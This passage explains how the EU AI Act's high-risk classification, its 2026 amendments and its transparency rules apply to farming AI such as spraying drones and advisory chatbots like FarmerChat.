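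Most farm advice probably falls outside the rule. One of the two ways a system can be high-risk is to belong to a listed area of use, such as education, employment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. *The EU AI Act and the Food System* (Val, 2025) shows that farming isn't on the list, although safety components in the water supply are. A system that decided who received a farm subsidy might count under access to public services, but one that recommends sowing dates would not.

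A system can also qualify through product safety law if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Val concludes that in farming this mainly affects AI safety components in vehicles and machinery. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two farm examples. AI in a drone or robot that forecasts yields or optimises irrigation is normally not a safety component. AI that chooses which areas of a field to spray may be one, because it could endanger people nearby if it failed to account for them. The guidelines count drift as a type of malfunction, so a sprayer that gradually became worse at recognising people would clearly be malfunctioning.

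Somewhat oddly, a spraying machine may be high-risk, but a chatbot that tells a farmer to mix ten times the safe dose probably isn't, because it isn't part of a regulated product. Val points out that when a system only gives advice, a person remains in control, though wrong predictions can still cause harm when people act on them. That control means less if the farmer can't check the dose.

The requirement that a system "continues to learn" would exclude others. Val quotes the Act, which explains adaptiveness as a system's ability to learn by itself and change while in use. A service like FarmerChat may not fit that description. Farmers' questions shape what the experts correct, but the experts approve corrections before developers retrain the model.

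The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also delayed the rule, to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They also narrow the meaning of "safety component", so that systems meant only to assist users or optimise performance don't count as having a safety function. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market before the start date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether regular retraining would count as such a change.

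Operators of farm chatbots in the EU must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. This is one of the EU AI Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The Act generally doesn't cover services used only by farmers in Kenya or India, unless the organisation that provides or runs them has a base in the EU or sells them there.

An operator not covered by the law could still easily follow the rule on feedback loops. The questions FarmerChat suggests are outputs that can become inputs when farmers tap them. If the software labelled each question as tapped, typed or spoken, staff could leave out the tapped ones when deciding which topics experts should review first.
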